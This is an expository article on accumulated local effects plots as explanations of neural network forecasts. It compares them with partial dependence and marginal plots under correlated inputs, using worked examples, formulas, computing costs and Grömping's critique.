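# Accumulated Local Effects Plots as Explanations of Neural Network Forecasts

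## Neural network forecasts and the problem of correlated inputs

An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot shows how a trained model's predictions change, on average, as one of its input variables changes. Apley and Zhu (2016) introduced it in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* for models with strongly correlated inputs, where the older and more popular partial dependence plot can mislead. The method works on any model that turns numbers into a prediction. Forecasters have adopted it because a neural network can predict well even when its users cannot see which inputs drove the prediction, or in which direction. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, describe its use in forecasting financial volatility, where it has helped analysts spot thresholds and other nonlinear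 patterns.

### From inputs to forecast

A neural network makes a forecast from a list of numbers. Some are lags, which are recent values of the quantity being forecast, such as electricity demand yesterday and the day before. Others are variables that might help predict it, like the temperature, the hour or a marker for public holidays. The network returns a single number, which could be tomorrow's demand or the probability of a recession within a year. It computes this number using weights, which are adjusted during training so that the predictions come close to past outcomes.

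The main real-data example in Apley and Zhu is about as small as such models get. It predicts how many bicycles people rent in Washington, D.C., in a given hour, from eleven inputs that include the month, the hour, the temperature and the wind speed. The training data cover 17,393 hours from 2011 and 2012, and in cross-validation the model accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in rentals. The network has ten hidden nodes, which are intermediate units between input and output. Each node multiplies the eleven inputs by eleven weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through an S-shaped function $s$. The output node then does the same with the ten results:

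$$f(x) = s\Big(b + \sum_{h=1}^{10} v_h\, s(u_h)\Big), \qquad u_h = a_h + \sum_{j=1}^{11} w_{hj}\,x_j$$

That makes 131 weights and constants. A reader who wants to know what temperature does in this model will find ten weights attached to it, one per node, quite possibly with different signs. None of them is the answer. The slope of the prediction with respect to input $j$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{h=1}^{10} v_h\, w_{hj}\, s'(u_h)$$

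and every $u_h$ depends on all eleven inputs. So the slope for temperature on a humid Monday morning differs from the slope on a dry Sunday night. In a linear regression, by contrast, the slope is one coefficient, the same everywhere, and the analyst can read it off the page.

Modern networks are so large that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, according to Molnar (2025) in *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretable machine learning. Molnar sees no chance of a human following the path from input to output. A neural network is a black box in this sense. Anyone with the file can print the weights, but they are too numerous and interdependent to interpret, so people study the model through its inputs and outputs.

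### Explaining a model from the outside

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. It is model-agnostic if it requires only the ability to feed in inputs and collect predictions. According to Molnar, model-agnostic methods typically take a sample of the data, alter it, run the model on the altered data, and aggregate the results. These methods are attractive because an analyst can replace a neural network with a set of decision trees and keep the same kind of explanation, or keep the network and change the explanation.

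Some of these methods yield an importance measure, a single number for how strongly an input affects the predictions. Others yield an effect curve, which plots some average of the prediction against the input. The curve shows the direction and shape of the effect as well as its size. Apley and Zhu argue that this information matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy. If a medical model's curve for age shows the predicted risk of a cardiac event falling as patients get older, either the model is unreliable or its makers have found something surprising. Regulators also have reason to examine these curves, for instance to check that a credit model does not penalise applicants for their age or race.

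What such a curve should show is easiest to say for an additive model, one whose prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here the main effect of input 1, the part of the prediction that belongs to that input alone, is $f_1$. Most fitted networks are not additive because they contain interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the bicycle model, bad weather lowers predicted rentals more at rush hour than at quiet times. One can still write the prediction as a sum of main effects, terms for pairs of inputs, terms for triples and so on, but there is more than one defensible way to divide it up. Two effect curves for the same input of the same model can therefore differ even when both are computed correctly.

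### Two ways to average

To draw a curve for one input, the analyst has to account for all the others, usually by averaging over them. There are two obvious ways to take this average.

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed the partial dependence (PD) plot, which Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, calls an established tool for black box models. With two inputs, its formula and its estimate from $n$ observations are

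$$PD_1(x_1) = E\big[f(x_1, X_2)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_1, x_{i,2})$$

The height of the temperature curve at 26 °C is the model's average prediction over all rows of the data, with the temperature in every row set to 26 °C and the other inputs unchanged. Repeating this calculation at other temperatures gives the rest of the curve.

The marginal plot (M plot) uses only the observations that really have about the given value:

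$$M_1(x_1) = E\big[f(X_1, X_2)\mid X_1 = x_1\big]$$

To estimate this, the analyst sets the first input to $x_1$ in every observation where it already lies close to $x_1$, and averages the model's predictions for those observations. At 26 °C the M plot averages the predictions for days that were in fact about that warm, and ignores the rest.

If the inputs are independent, the other inputs have the same distribution on warm days as on all days, so the two curves coincide. *PDP and Correlated Features*, a chapter in an online textbook from LMU Munich, notes that independence is unlikely in many practical applications.

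### What correlation does to each average

Temperature and month are an everyday pair of correlated inputs. Suppose that a model of daily bicycle rentals starts from 1,000, adds 50 for each degree of temperature, and adds a further 600 if the month is July, when the tourists come. Suppose also that half the training data are January days with temperatures around 2 °C, and half are July days with temperatures around 26 °C. The model then gives these predictions:

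| | 2 °C | 26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,100 | 2,300 (no such days in the data) |
| July | 1,700 (no such days in the data) | 2,900 |

By construction, the effect of going from 2 to 26 degrees is 24 × 50 = 1,200 rentals. The M plot does not recover it. At 2 °C it averages January days and gives 1,100; at 26 °C it averages July days and gives 2,900. The rise is 1,800, and 600 of that comes from the tourists. The general formula for an additive model of two inputs makes the source of the error visible:

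$$M_1(x_1) = f_1(x_1) + E\big[f_2(X_2)\mid X_1 = x_1\big]$$

When the second input tends to change with the first, the second term usually changes too, so the curve attributes the second input's effect to the first. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias in regression. Friedman considered this kind of averaging in 2001 and objected to it for the same reason. More data will not remove the bias, because the flaw is in the quantity the plot estimates.

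The PD plot shows the correct effect of temperature in the example. Its height is (1,100 + 1,700) / 2 = 1,400 at 2 °C and (2,300 + 2,900) / 2 = 2,600 at 26 °C, a rise of 1,200. For any additive model, the PD curve equals $f_1(x_1)$ plus a constant, however strongly the inputs correlate. But half of the predictions in those averages are for hot January days and near-freezing July days, which do not occur in the data. This does no harm in the example because the formula is assumed to hold everywhere, but nothing guarantees that a neural network predicts such days correctly. Training never compared its prediction for a hot January day with an outcome, so a network that returned 3,300 there instead of 2,300 would fit the data equally well. The PD curve would then reach 3,100 at 26 °C, and the apparent effect of temperature would grow from 1,200 to 1,700, even though no prediction for a day that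 resembles the training data had changed.

The data envelope is the region of input combinations in which the training data lie, and using a model's output outside it is extrapolation. Checking each input separately will not reveal the problem, because 26 °C is an ordinary temperature and January is an ordinary month, but the combination is not ordinary. Apley and Zhu illustrate this with 200 points scattered closely around the diagonal of a square. Where the first input is 0.3, nearly all plausible values of the second lie within about 0.15 of 0.3. The PD average at that point still runs over the second input's whole range, most of which contains no data for that value of the first input. Apley and Zhu note that a simple formula of the correct form might still be reliable outside the envelope, but that a flexible model such as a regression tree cannot be expected to be.

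Other examples are more absurd. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight, where the PD average at a height of two metres can include people who weigh less than 50 kg. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, consider a model with inputs for gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column, a common way to measure an input's importance, would mean evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, also warns in *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* that correlated inputs lead to "absurd data points".

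The problem was known before ALE plots appeared. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables*, Hooker (2007) warned that common diagnostics can put too much weight on how a function behaves in regions of very low probability. Hooker proposed splitting the function into main effects and interactions, giving weight to the regions where data are dense. This approach is principled, but it takes a lot of computation because the analyst has to estimate many of the terms together. In *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, the slides for a talk on their own method, Apley and Zhu grant that such decompositions have good theoretical properties but call them "horribly computationally expensive".

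### Why forecasting data are especially prone to this

Those slides also describe correlated inputs as almost universal in large observational data sets. The problem is worse than usual in forecasting data, for several reasons that tend to occur together.

The most basic source of correlation is that the past values of a series resemble each other. If this hour's temperature is 3 °C, the last hour's was probably between 1 and 5 °C. A forecaster that takes the last 24 hourly values as inputs therefore has inputs that rise and fall nearly together. Suppose a series is normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring values. Once the latest value is known, the standard deviation of the value before it shrinks to $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2}$, or about 31 percent, of its usual size. A PD plot for the latest value nevertheless pairs every candidate value with every recorded history.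 The rows it averages over will include a winter day that stays near freezing for 23 hours and then jumps to 30 °C.

Weather and calendar inputs also share causes. The month, the temperature and the hours of daylight all change with the season. The bicycle data include both the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which are nearly the same variable. Apley and Zhu left out the date and the season because these depend on the other inputs, but the remaining eleven were still highly correlated.

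Some calendar inputs are tied together by definition. In the same data, a working day is any day that is neither a holiday nor part of a weekend. Setting the working-day marker to "yes" in every row, as a PD plot requires, produces Sundays that are working days, which no amount of extra data would contain. The same problem affects inputs that forecasters compute from other inputs. If a network receives the last seven daily values and also their average, changing one of the seven while the average stays fixed describes a week that cannot exist. This is a problem for every method that changes one input at a time, including ALE, though a small change distorts the data less than a large one.

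Economic series also have trends and regime changes. Two series that both grow over a decade will correlate even if they are unrelated. A model may also take a dozen monthly or quarterly lags of each series as inputs. García-García and colleagues warn that explanation methods that assume independent inputs can break this temporal structure and create incoherent economic scenarios.

### Four responses

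Researchers disagree about how to explain predictions when inputs are correlated. Apley and Zhu would replace the PD plot with the ALE plot, which averages small changes in the prediction among observations near each value of an input and then adds up the averages. One reason to keep the PD plot is that its meaning is plain. It shows the average prediction after someone sets one input of the model to a chosen value. Molnar explains that the plot therefore has a causal interpretation for the model, though not necessarily for the world. Other researchers distrust any single average, because an input that raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half can produce a flat line. They would draw a curve for each observation or for separate subgroups. Some would rather train a model that people can read directly, such as a regression with few terms or a short decision tree, than explain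 a black box afterward, and they would accept any loss of accuracy.

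## The case for accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu (2020) wanted to use realistic observations, as the M plot does, but avoid its bias, so they averaged changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves.

### Averaging changes

The local effect of an input is the change in one observation's prediction when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. In a smooth model, this is the slope of the prediction with respect to the input. For two inputs, the ALE curve of the first is

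$$ALE_1(x_1) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x_1} E\left[\frac{\partial f(X_1, X_2)}{\partial X_1}\,\Big|\, X_1 = z\right] dz \;-\; \text{constant}$$

From the inside out, the formula takes the slope of the prediction with respect to the first input and averages it over the observations whose first input is about $z$, the same observations an M plot would use. It then adds up these averages from $x_{\min}$, a value just below the smallest observation, to $x_1$. The constant shifts the curve up or down so that its average height over the data is zero.

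Taking a slope and then integrating it would normally lead back to the starting point. It does not do so here because of the averaging in between, as the slopes of the three curves show:

$$PD_1'(x_1) = E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x_1, X_2)\right]$$

$$M_1'(x_1) = E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\,\Big|\, X_1 = x_1\right] + \int f(x_1, x_2)\,\frac{\partial p(x_2 \mid x_1)}{\partial x_1}\,dx_2$$

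$$ALE_1'(x_1) = E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\,\Big|\, X_1 = x_1\right]$$

In the second line, $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ is the distribution of the second input among observations with a given value of the first. The integral there captures the change in the average prediction that arises because warm days also differ from cold days in other ways. This change is the omitted-variable bias, which ALE and PD curves both leave out. Both curves accumulate the same kind of local effect and differ only in which observations they use to calculate it. At 26 °C, a PD curve uses the slope for every row in the data, with the temperature reset to that value, while an ALE curve uses only the days that were about that warm.

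Some models have no useful slope. A regression tree predicts a constant within each of its regions and jumps at the boundaries, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Apley and Zhu therefore state the general definition in terms of small differences. They cut the range of input $j$ into $K$ intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$, and let the intervals shrink:

$$g_j(x) = \lim_{K \to \infty} \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} E\Big[f(z_k, X_{\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1}, X_{\setminus j}) \,\Big|\, X_j \in (z_{k-1}, z_k]\Big]$$

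Here $X_{\setminus j}$ stands for all the inputs except $j$, and $k(x)$ is the index of the interval containing $x$. For a smooth model, this limit equals the integral above, before centring. Where the average prediction jumps, the limit includes the size of the jump, so a tree's ALE curve is a step function.

### Computing the curve

An analyst has a finite data set, so the estimate uses a fixed number of bins and ordinary averages:

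1. Cut the observed range of the input into $K$ bins at its quantiles, so that each bin holds about $n/K$ of the $n$ observations.
2. For each observation, compute two predictions, one with the input moved to the upper edge of its bin and one with it moved to the lower edge. Leave the other inputs as observed.
3. Subtract the lower prediction from the upper one, and average these differences within each bin.
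4. Add up the bin averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the average height of the resulting curve over the data.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$\hat g_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n(k)} \sum_{i:\, x_{i,j} \in (z_{k-1}, z_k]} \Big[f(z_k, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\setminus j})\Big]$$

where $n(k)$ is the number of observations in bin $k$. Step 5 then subtracts $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat g_j(x_{i,j})$.

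*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) and Package ALEPlot*, Zhu and Apley's guide to their R software, recommends setting $K$, the number of bins, to around 100. Narrow bins keep the moves short but leave few observations in each average. Apley and Zhu prove that the estimate approaches the model's true ALE curve as the data grow. According to *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026), that result requires the number of observations to grow fast enough relative to the number of bins.

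Take the product model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and six observations in which the two inputs rise together. Whole-number bin edges keep the arithmetic simple, and each bin still holds two observations. In the first bin, the observation (0.5, 1) moves to (1, 1) and to (0, 1), where the predictions are 1 and 0, a difference of 1. The observation (0.8, 2) moves to (1, 2) and (0, 2), a difference of 2. The remaining bins work the same way:

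| Bin for $x_1$ | Observations | Differences | Bin average | Running sum | Centred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1] | (0.5, 1), (0.8, 2) | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3.67 |
| (1, 2] | (1.4, 2), (1.9, 4) | 2, 4 | 3 | 4.5 | −0.67 |
| (2, 3] | (2.3, 4), (2.8, 6) | 4, 6 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.33 |

The centring constant is the average of the running sums over the six observations, (2 × 1.5 + 2 × 4.5 + 2 × 9.5) / 6 = 5.17. Each running sum is the curve's uncentred height at the upper edge of a bin, and the uncentred height at $x_1 = 0$ is zero. Software usually joins the values at the edges with straight lines.

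The PD curve for the same six observations is a straight line. Its height at any $x_1$ is $x_1$ times the average of all six values of $x_2$, which is 19/6, so its slope is 3.17. Both curves rise by 9.5 between 0 and 3, a coincidence that depends on the bins having equal widths and equal counts. But the ALE curve is shallow at the left, where the observations have small values of $x_2$, and steep at the right, where $x_2$ is large. The PD method has to evaluate the model at (3, 1) to extend its line to $x_1 = 3$, even though every observation with $x_1$ above 2 has an $x_2$ of at least 4.

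For a neural network, step 2 can also use derivatives, which the training software already computes. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) takes the network's slope at each observation instead of moving the observation, so it creates no artificial data points. In the product model, this gives the same bin averages of 1.5, 3 and 5, because the prediction is a straight line in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$.

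### How short moves limit extrapolation

Step 2 still produces unobserved input combinations, but the argument for ALE is that they lie close to observed ones. In the earlier example of 200 points scattered around the diagonal of a square, a typical bin is about 0.02 wide with 50 bins, the number the package guide uses for data of this kind. Each point therefore moves sideways by at most about 0.02 and stays in or very near the cloud. The PD plot moves the same points by up to the full width of the square.

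The protection depends on having data all along the input's range. The earlier rental example has no days between 2 °C in January and 26 °C in July, so some bin has to span that gap. If the bin runs from 2 to 26 °C and contains the July days, step 2 moves each of them to 2 °C, and the model has to make a prediction for a near-freezing July day. The formula assumed in that example still gives the correct answer, 2,900 − 1,700 = 1,200. With a neural network, there would be no more reason to trust that prediction than the ones behind the PD plot. Quantile bins make such gaps easy to miss, because a bin with the usual number of observations can still be very wide. *Accumulated Local Effects*, from the documentation of Alibi, a Python library for explaining models, describes a partial remedy. Alibi's plots mark the deciles of the data along the horizontal axis, so a reader can see where the curve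 spans long stretches between observations.

### Why differences remove the other inputs

ALE limits extrapolation by making only short moves. It avoids the bias of the M plot, which uses the same nearby observations, by taking both predictions in each difference from the same row of data. Whatever the other inputs contribute on their own appears in both predictions and cancels. Apley and Zhu call this paired differencing. Statisticians use the same method when they weigh each patient before and after a treatment, so that differences between heavy and light patients cancel.

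Suppose the two inputs are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2$. The difference for an observation in bin $k$ is

$$(z_k + x_{i,2}^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_{i,2}^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$$

The second input has gone. Adding up the bin widths gives $x_1$, and subtracting the mean of 1/2 centres the curve. All the curves for this model can be worked out exactly:

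| | Curve for $x_1$ | Curve for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Term in the model | $x_1$ | $x_2^2$ |
| PD plot | $x_1 + 1/3$ | $x_2^2 + 1/2$ |
| M plot | $x_1 + x_1^2$ | $x_2 + x_2^2$ |
| ALE plot | $x_1 - 1/2$ | $x_2^2 - 1/3$ |

The M plot draws the same curve for both inputs, although the model is linear in one and quadratic in the other. It also shows a total rise of 2, twice the correct value of 1. The PD and ALE curves both have the correct shape and differ only by a constant.

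This is an instance of what Apley and Zhu call additive recovery. For an additive model, the ALE curve for input $j$ is $f_j$ plus a constant, however strongly the inputs correlate. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, state a version that asks for less. Only the input on the axis has to enter additively:

$$f(x) = f_j(x_j) + f_{\setminus j}(x_{\setminus j})$$

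The other inputs may interact with each other in any way, because $f_{\setminus j}$ cancels in the difference. Every observation in bin $k$ therefore has the same difference, $f_j(z_k) - f_j(z_{k-1})$, which is also the bin average, so the running sum of the averages is $f_j(z_k) - f_j(z_0)$. This means the estimate has exactly the right shape at the bin edges, even with one observation per bin, and is flat for an input that the model ignores.

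PD plots also have additive recovery, so the property does not by itself favour ALE. But the PD argument holds only if the model is additive for every pairing of a value on the axis with a recorded row, including pairings that never occur, while for ALE the model has to be additive only in the narrow strip around the data that the short moves reach. When Apley and Zhu simulated flexible models with strongly correlated inputs, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects, while many of the PD curves did not.

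### What happens when inputs interact

Paired differencing removes the model terms that do not involve the plotted input. The local effect therefore depends only on that input's main effect and the interactions that include it (Heiß, 2026, *SAILS*). With two inputs and $f = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$, the average difference in a bin of $x_1$ is the change in $f_1$ plus the average change in $f_{12}$ for the observations in that bin. The average change in $f_{12}$ depends on which observations those are.

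The ALE curve for $x_1 x_2$ bends because the local effect of $x_1$ in that model is $x_2$, and observations with a large $x_1$ tend to have a large $x_2$. The curve therefore reflects both the model's formula and the way the inputs move together in the data. The PD line instead has a property that Apley and Zhu call multiplicative recovery. When the model is a function of $x_1$ times a function of the remaining inputs, the PD curve for $x_1$ has the shape of the first function, up to a constant factor. ALE curves share this property only if $x_1$ is independent of the remaining inputs.

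Apley and Zhu doubt that the property is desirable when the inputs are dependent. Their example is the product of two correlated normal inputs, for which the PD curve is flat and the ALE curve is a parabola. They concede that neither curve is clearly more meaningful, and that a strong interaction makes it unwise to interpret any main effect in isolation. Additive recovery is therefore the stronger argument for ALE. When the plotted input interacts strongly with others, the choice between the curves depends on what the analyst wants an average to represent, and the analyst also needs a plot for a pair of inputs.

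### Plots for pairs of inputs

A second-order ALE plot shows the interaction between two inputs as a surface or a contour map. The method cuts the ranges of both inputs into bins, which together form a grid of rectangular cells. For each observation in a cell, it computes a difference of differences:

$$\big[f(z_k, z_m) - f(z_{k-1}, z_m)\big] - \big[f(z_k, z_{m-1}) - f(z_{k-1}, z_{m-1})\big]$$

The two arguments are the inputs of interest, and all the others stay as observed. The first bracket is the effect of moving one input across the cell while the other is at its upper edge, and the second is the effect of the same move with the other at its lower edge. If the inputs do not interact, the brackets are equal and the result is zero. For the function $x_1 x_2$ on the cell where $x_1$ runs from 1 to 2 and $x_2$ from 2 to 4, the result is (8 − 4) − (4 − 2) = 2, which is the area of the cell.

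The method averages these values within each cell and adds them up in both directions. It then subtracts the accumulated surface's main effects and mean, leaving only the interaction. A two-way PD plot shows the total effect of the two inputs, so the two kinds of plot can look very different for the same model. SLDS LMU's lecture *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot* shows both for temperature and humidity in a model of daily bicycle rentals. The PD plot's colour scale runs from about 3,000 to 5,000 rentals, and the ALE plot's from about −100 to 300.

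It is easy to misread a pure interaction as a total effect. In the package guide, Zhu and Apley fit a set of boosted decision trees to 30,162 people from 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For 75-year-olds, the interaction surface falls by 0.5 as weekly working hours rise from 35 to 80. (The unit is the log-odds, a rescaled probability.) A hasty reader would conclude that long hours lower the predicted chance of a high income at that age. But the main effect of hours rises by more than the interaction falls, and the sum of the two still goes up by about 0.6. The interaction shows only that extra hours raise the prediction less for 75-year-olds than for 25-year-olds. To see the joint effect of inputs $j$ and $l$, the analyst has to plot

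$$E[f(X)] + f_j(x_j) + f_l(x_l) + f_{jl}(x_j, x_l)$$

Correlation makes these surfaces harder to estimate. If two inputs rise together, few or no observations combine a low value of one with a high value of the other. Quantile bins guarantee enough data in every row and column of the grid, but not in every cell. Apley and Zhu's software fills an empty cell with a weighted average from the nearest occupied cells, and it can mark empty cells with black rectangles. Apley and Zhu prove that the value used to fill a cell outside the convex hull of the data (the smallest region without dents that contains all the points) does not affect the surface inside the hull. There is no such guarantee for an empty cell within the hull, and the surface then partly reflects the rule for filling gaps.

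The same construction extends to three or more inputs, and the average prediction, all main effects and all interactions add up exactly to the model. To check whether plots of single inputs and pairs are enough, Zhu and Apley add up the average, the main effects and the second-order effects, and compute the share of the variance in the predictions that this sum accounts for. Interactions among three or more inputs are negligible if the share is close to one, but if it is well below one, no collection of curves and contour maps will describe the model fully.

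Hooker's earlier decomposition yields the same kinds of pieces. It is computationally demanding, and Apley and Zhu point out that it also requires an estimate of the joint distribution of all the inputs, which is difficult to obtain when there are many. They also object in principle to any decomposition that requires the main effects to be uncorrelated. For the model $x_1 + x_2$ with correlated inputs, the natural main effects are $x_1$ and $x_2$, but such a decomposition has to return something else because these are correlated.

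### Inputs without a natural order

ALE computes differences only between neighbouring values of an input and then accumulates them, so the values need an order. Hours and temperatures already have one. For weather types, regions or product categories, the analyst must choose an order, and the choice affects the result.

Apley and Zhu order the categories to keep extrapolation low. For every pair of categories, they compare the distributions of each other input in the two categories. For a numerical input, they measure the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. They add these gaps over all the other inputs to get a single dissimilarity for the pair. Multidimensional scaling then places the categories along a line so that similar ones are close together. Suppose the categories are the seasons and the other input is temperature. Alphabetical order would put summer next to winter,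 so step 2 would relabel freezing winter days as summer days. Ordering by similarity would put spring or autumn between them.

The R package ale has a different default, according to its change log on R-universe. It keeps unordered categories in the order stored with the data, or sorts them alphabetically if they are plain text. Two packages can therefore draw different curves for the same input of the same network. Alibi users are advised to leave out categorical inputs, because ALE has no consistent formulation for them and the results would be misleading.

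That advice is stricter than necessary for categories with an obvious similarity order, but the worry behind it is sound. The case for ALE depends on small steps, and collecting more data cannot shrink a step between categories. A yes-or-no input such as a holiday marker is the extreme case, because its only step crosses the input's whole range.

### Cost

An ALE curve needs two predictions per observation, or $2n$ for $n$ observations, regardless of the number of bins. A PD curve drawn at $K$ points needs $K \times n$. For a pair of inputs, ALE needs $4n$ predictions and PD needs $K^2 \times n$. With $K = 50$, the PD plot takes 25 times as many predictions as the ALE plot for one input and 625 times as many for two.

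Apley and Zhu timed both methods on a laptop, using their bicycle network, its 17,393 hourly observations and $K = 100$:

| | Predictions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ALE, one input | 34,786 | under 1 second |
| PD, one input | 1,739,300 | about 5 seconds |
| ALE, two inputs | 69,572 | under 1 second |
| PD, two inputs | 173,930,000 | about 8 minutes |

The time saved hardly matters for single inputs here, since few analysts will choose a method to save five seconds. It matters more for interactions, because the network's eleven inputs form 55 pairs. At these speeds, the PD plots for all the pairs would take more than seven hours, and the ALE plots less than a minute. The gap also widens as the number of observations $n$ grows. If the analyst uses finer bins as well, the work for a single ALE curve grows in proportion to $n$ and the work for a PD curve in proportion to $n^2$. However,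 an analyst can shorten a PD calculation by averaging over a random sample of the rows, so computing time alone is rarely a reason to give up a PD plot that is otherwise suitable.

### Reading the curve

The height of an ALE curve at a given value is the input's main effect there, relative to its average over the data. In Alibi's example, the model is $3x_1 + 2x_2^2$ and the estimated curve for $x_1$ has a height of 0.75 at $x_1 = 0.7$, so the effect of $x_1$ there is 0.75 above its average. The zero line has no further significance. Grömping notes that ALE plots do not provide a meaningful overall level and that the useful information is in the changes from one value to the next. Some plots add the average prediction to the curve, as Apley and Zhu do for the bicycle data, so that the axis shows a number of rentals while the curve keeps its shape.

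The slope is the more informative part of the curve because it shows how small changes in the input affect the prediction, on average, for observations near that value. The steeper the curve, the larger the average effect.

Apley and Zhu warn that an ALE plot is easy to misread as showing how the outcome would change if one input moved across its whole range while the others stayed fixed. They call this reading wrong even for an additive model. Changing one input that way would almost immediately take the inputs outside the data envelope, where nobody knows how the outcome behaves. ALE avoids using the model's predictions outside the envelope but does not make them any more reliable.

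They describe the curve as a way of joining many local effects so that readers can see them together. They illustrate this with an additive model in which the input's effect is $x_j^2$ and ten equal bins cover the range from 0 to 1. The average changes within the bins are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19. A bar chart of these ten numbers would contain the same information without suggesting movement from one end of the range to the other, but a parabola is much easier to recognise in the accumulated curve. Additive recovery justifies joining the local effects, since for an additive model they fit together into the correct function. Apley and Zhu add that, even then, the function may hold only where the inputs jointly stay within the data envelope.

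When inputs interact, the ALE curve may not describe the response of any observation. In the example with $f = x_1 x_2$, the prediction for each of the six observations changes linearly with $x_1$, with a slope equal to that observation's $x_2$. The ALE curve bends upward because its left part comes from observations with slopes of 1 and 2, and its right part from observations with slopes of 4 and 6. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 3 while holding $x_2$ at 2 would raise the prediction by 6, but the curve rises by 9.5.

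The same caution applies to a network that forecasts electricity demand from the last 24 hourly temperatures. If the ALE curve for the latest temperature slopes upward around 30 °C, then on hot days a slightly higher latest reading raises the forecast on average, with the other 23 readings unchanged. The difference in the curve's height between 0 °C and 30 °C does not show how much the forecast for any single day would change if only its latest reading rose from 0 °C to 30 °C, because it adds up small changes from cold, mild and hot days with different recent histories.

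## The case for partial dependence

A forecaster may still want to know how much the predictions would change on average if only the latest temperature reading rose from 0 °C to 30 °C. A PD plot gives this directly, as the difference between the curve's heights at the two temperatures. The height at $v$ is the model's average prediction when the input is set to $v$ in every row. Readers can understand this without knowing about bins or derivatives, and can check it by running the model.

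In *Effect Plots*, the manual for an R package that draws both PD and ALE curves, Mayer (2024) calls the "other things equal" clause behind PD "a blessing and a curse". The clause lets people read the curve much as they read a linear regression coefficient, but it requires extrapolation.

Zhu and Apley maintain that readers can interpret an ALE plot in the same way as a PD plot. That is true of additive models, but it is hard to reconcile with their warning against reading an ALE curve as the effect of moving one input across its whole range. Their better reply is that nobody should want to know that effect, because the network's prediction for a freezing day that suddenly jumps to 30 °C is close to arbitrary. Defenders of PD answer that the network does return a number for such a day, and that the PD plot shows it correctly.

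### Effects that multiply

Many quantities that people forecast behave more like products than sums. A cold evening may raise electricity demand by a certain percentage, which means more megawatts in a busy month than in a quiet one. If the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = g(x_1)\,h(x_2)$, then

$$PD_1(x_1) = g(x_1)\,E[h(X_2)], \qquad ALE_1'(x_1) = g'(x_1)\,E[h(X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1]$$

The PD formula multiplies $g$ by a single number, so the curve keeps its shape however strongly the inputs correlate. In the ALE formula, the multiplier changes along the axis. If $h$ averages 1 over the whole data set, but 0.8 on cold days and 1.2 on hot ones, the ALE curve is 20 percent shallower than $g$ at the cold end and 20 percent steeper at the hot end.

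Apley and Zhu base their doubts about this property on the example $f = x_1 x_2$ with correlated normal inputs, where the PD curve is flat and the ALE curve is a parabola. The local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$, which tends to have the same sign as $x_1$ when the correlation is positive. The parabola's slope also has the same sign as $x_1$, so they suggest that the ALE curve may be more revealing, though they call the debate "largely academic" when the interaction is so strong.

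But this example is extreme. The PD curve vanishes because $E[h(X_2)]$ is zero, whereas a seasonal multiplier in a demand forecast is positive. With a positive $h$, the PD curve has the shape of $g$, and the ALE curve rises and falls in the same places as $g$ but with distorted steepness, so the practical loss from using ALE is moderate. The loss disappears if the forecaster models the logarithm of demand, because the product becomes a sum and both methods recover its terms. PD also has this advantage only if the fitted network is a product everywhere, including for pairs of values that never occur together.

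### Grömping's comparison

Grömping makes the fullest case against ALE on these grounds, starting from a model simple enough to work out exactly:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 200 + x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_1 x_2$$

The inputs are normally distributed, with means of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 2 and 5. Grömping varies only the correlation between them and derives the curves for $x_2$:

| Correlation | PD curve | ALE curve (up to a constant) |
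|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | $210 + 0.5x_2$ | $2.3x_2 - 0.018x_2^2$ |
| 0 | $210 + 0.5x_2$ | $0.5x_2$ |
| 0.9 | $210 + 0.5x_2$ | $-1.3x_2 + 0.018x_2^2$ |

The model is the same in every row of the table, but the ALE curve bends down, runs straight or bends up because the local effect of $x_2$, $-0.5 + 0.1x_1$, depends on $x_1$. Over all the data, $x_1$ averages 10, so the effect averages 0.5. With a correlation of −0.9, $x_1$ averages only 6.4 among observations with $x_2 = 60$, so the ALE slope there is 0.14. At $x_2 = 40$, $x_1$ averages 13.6 and the slope is 0.86.

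Grömping considers this a serious defect because part of the interaction has moved into the main effect and is then missing from the ALE interaction plot. On this view, ALE has the same problem with changes in the prediction that the M plot has with the prediction itself.

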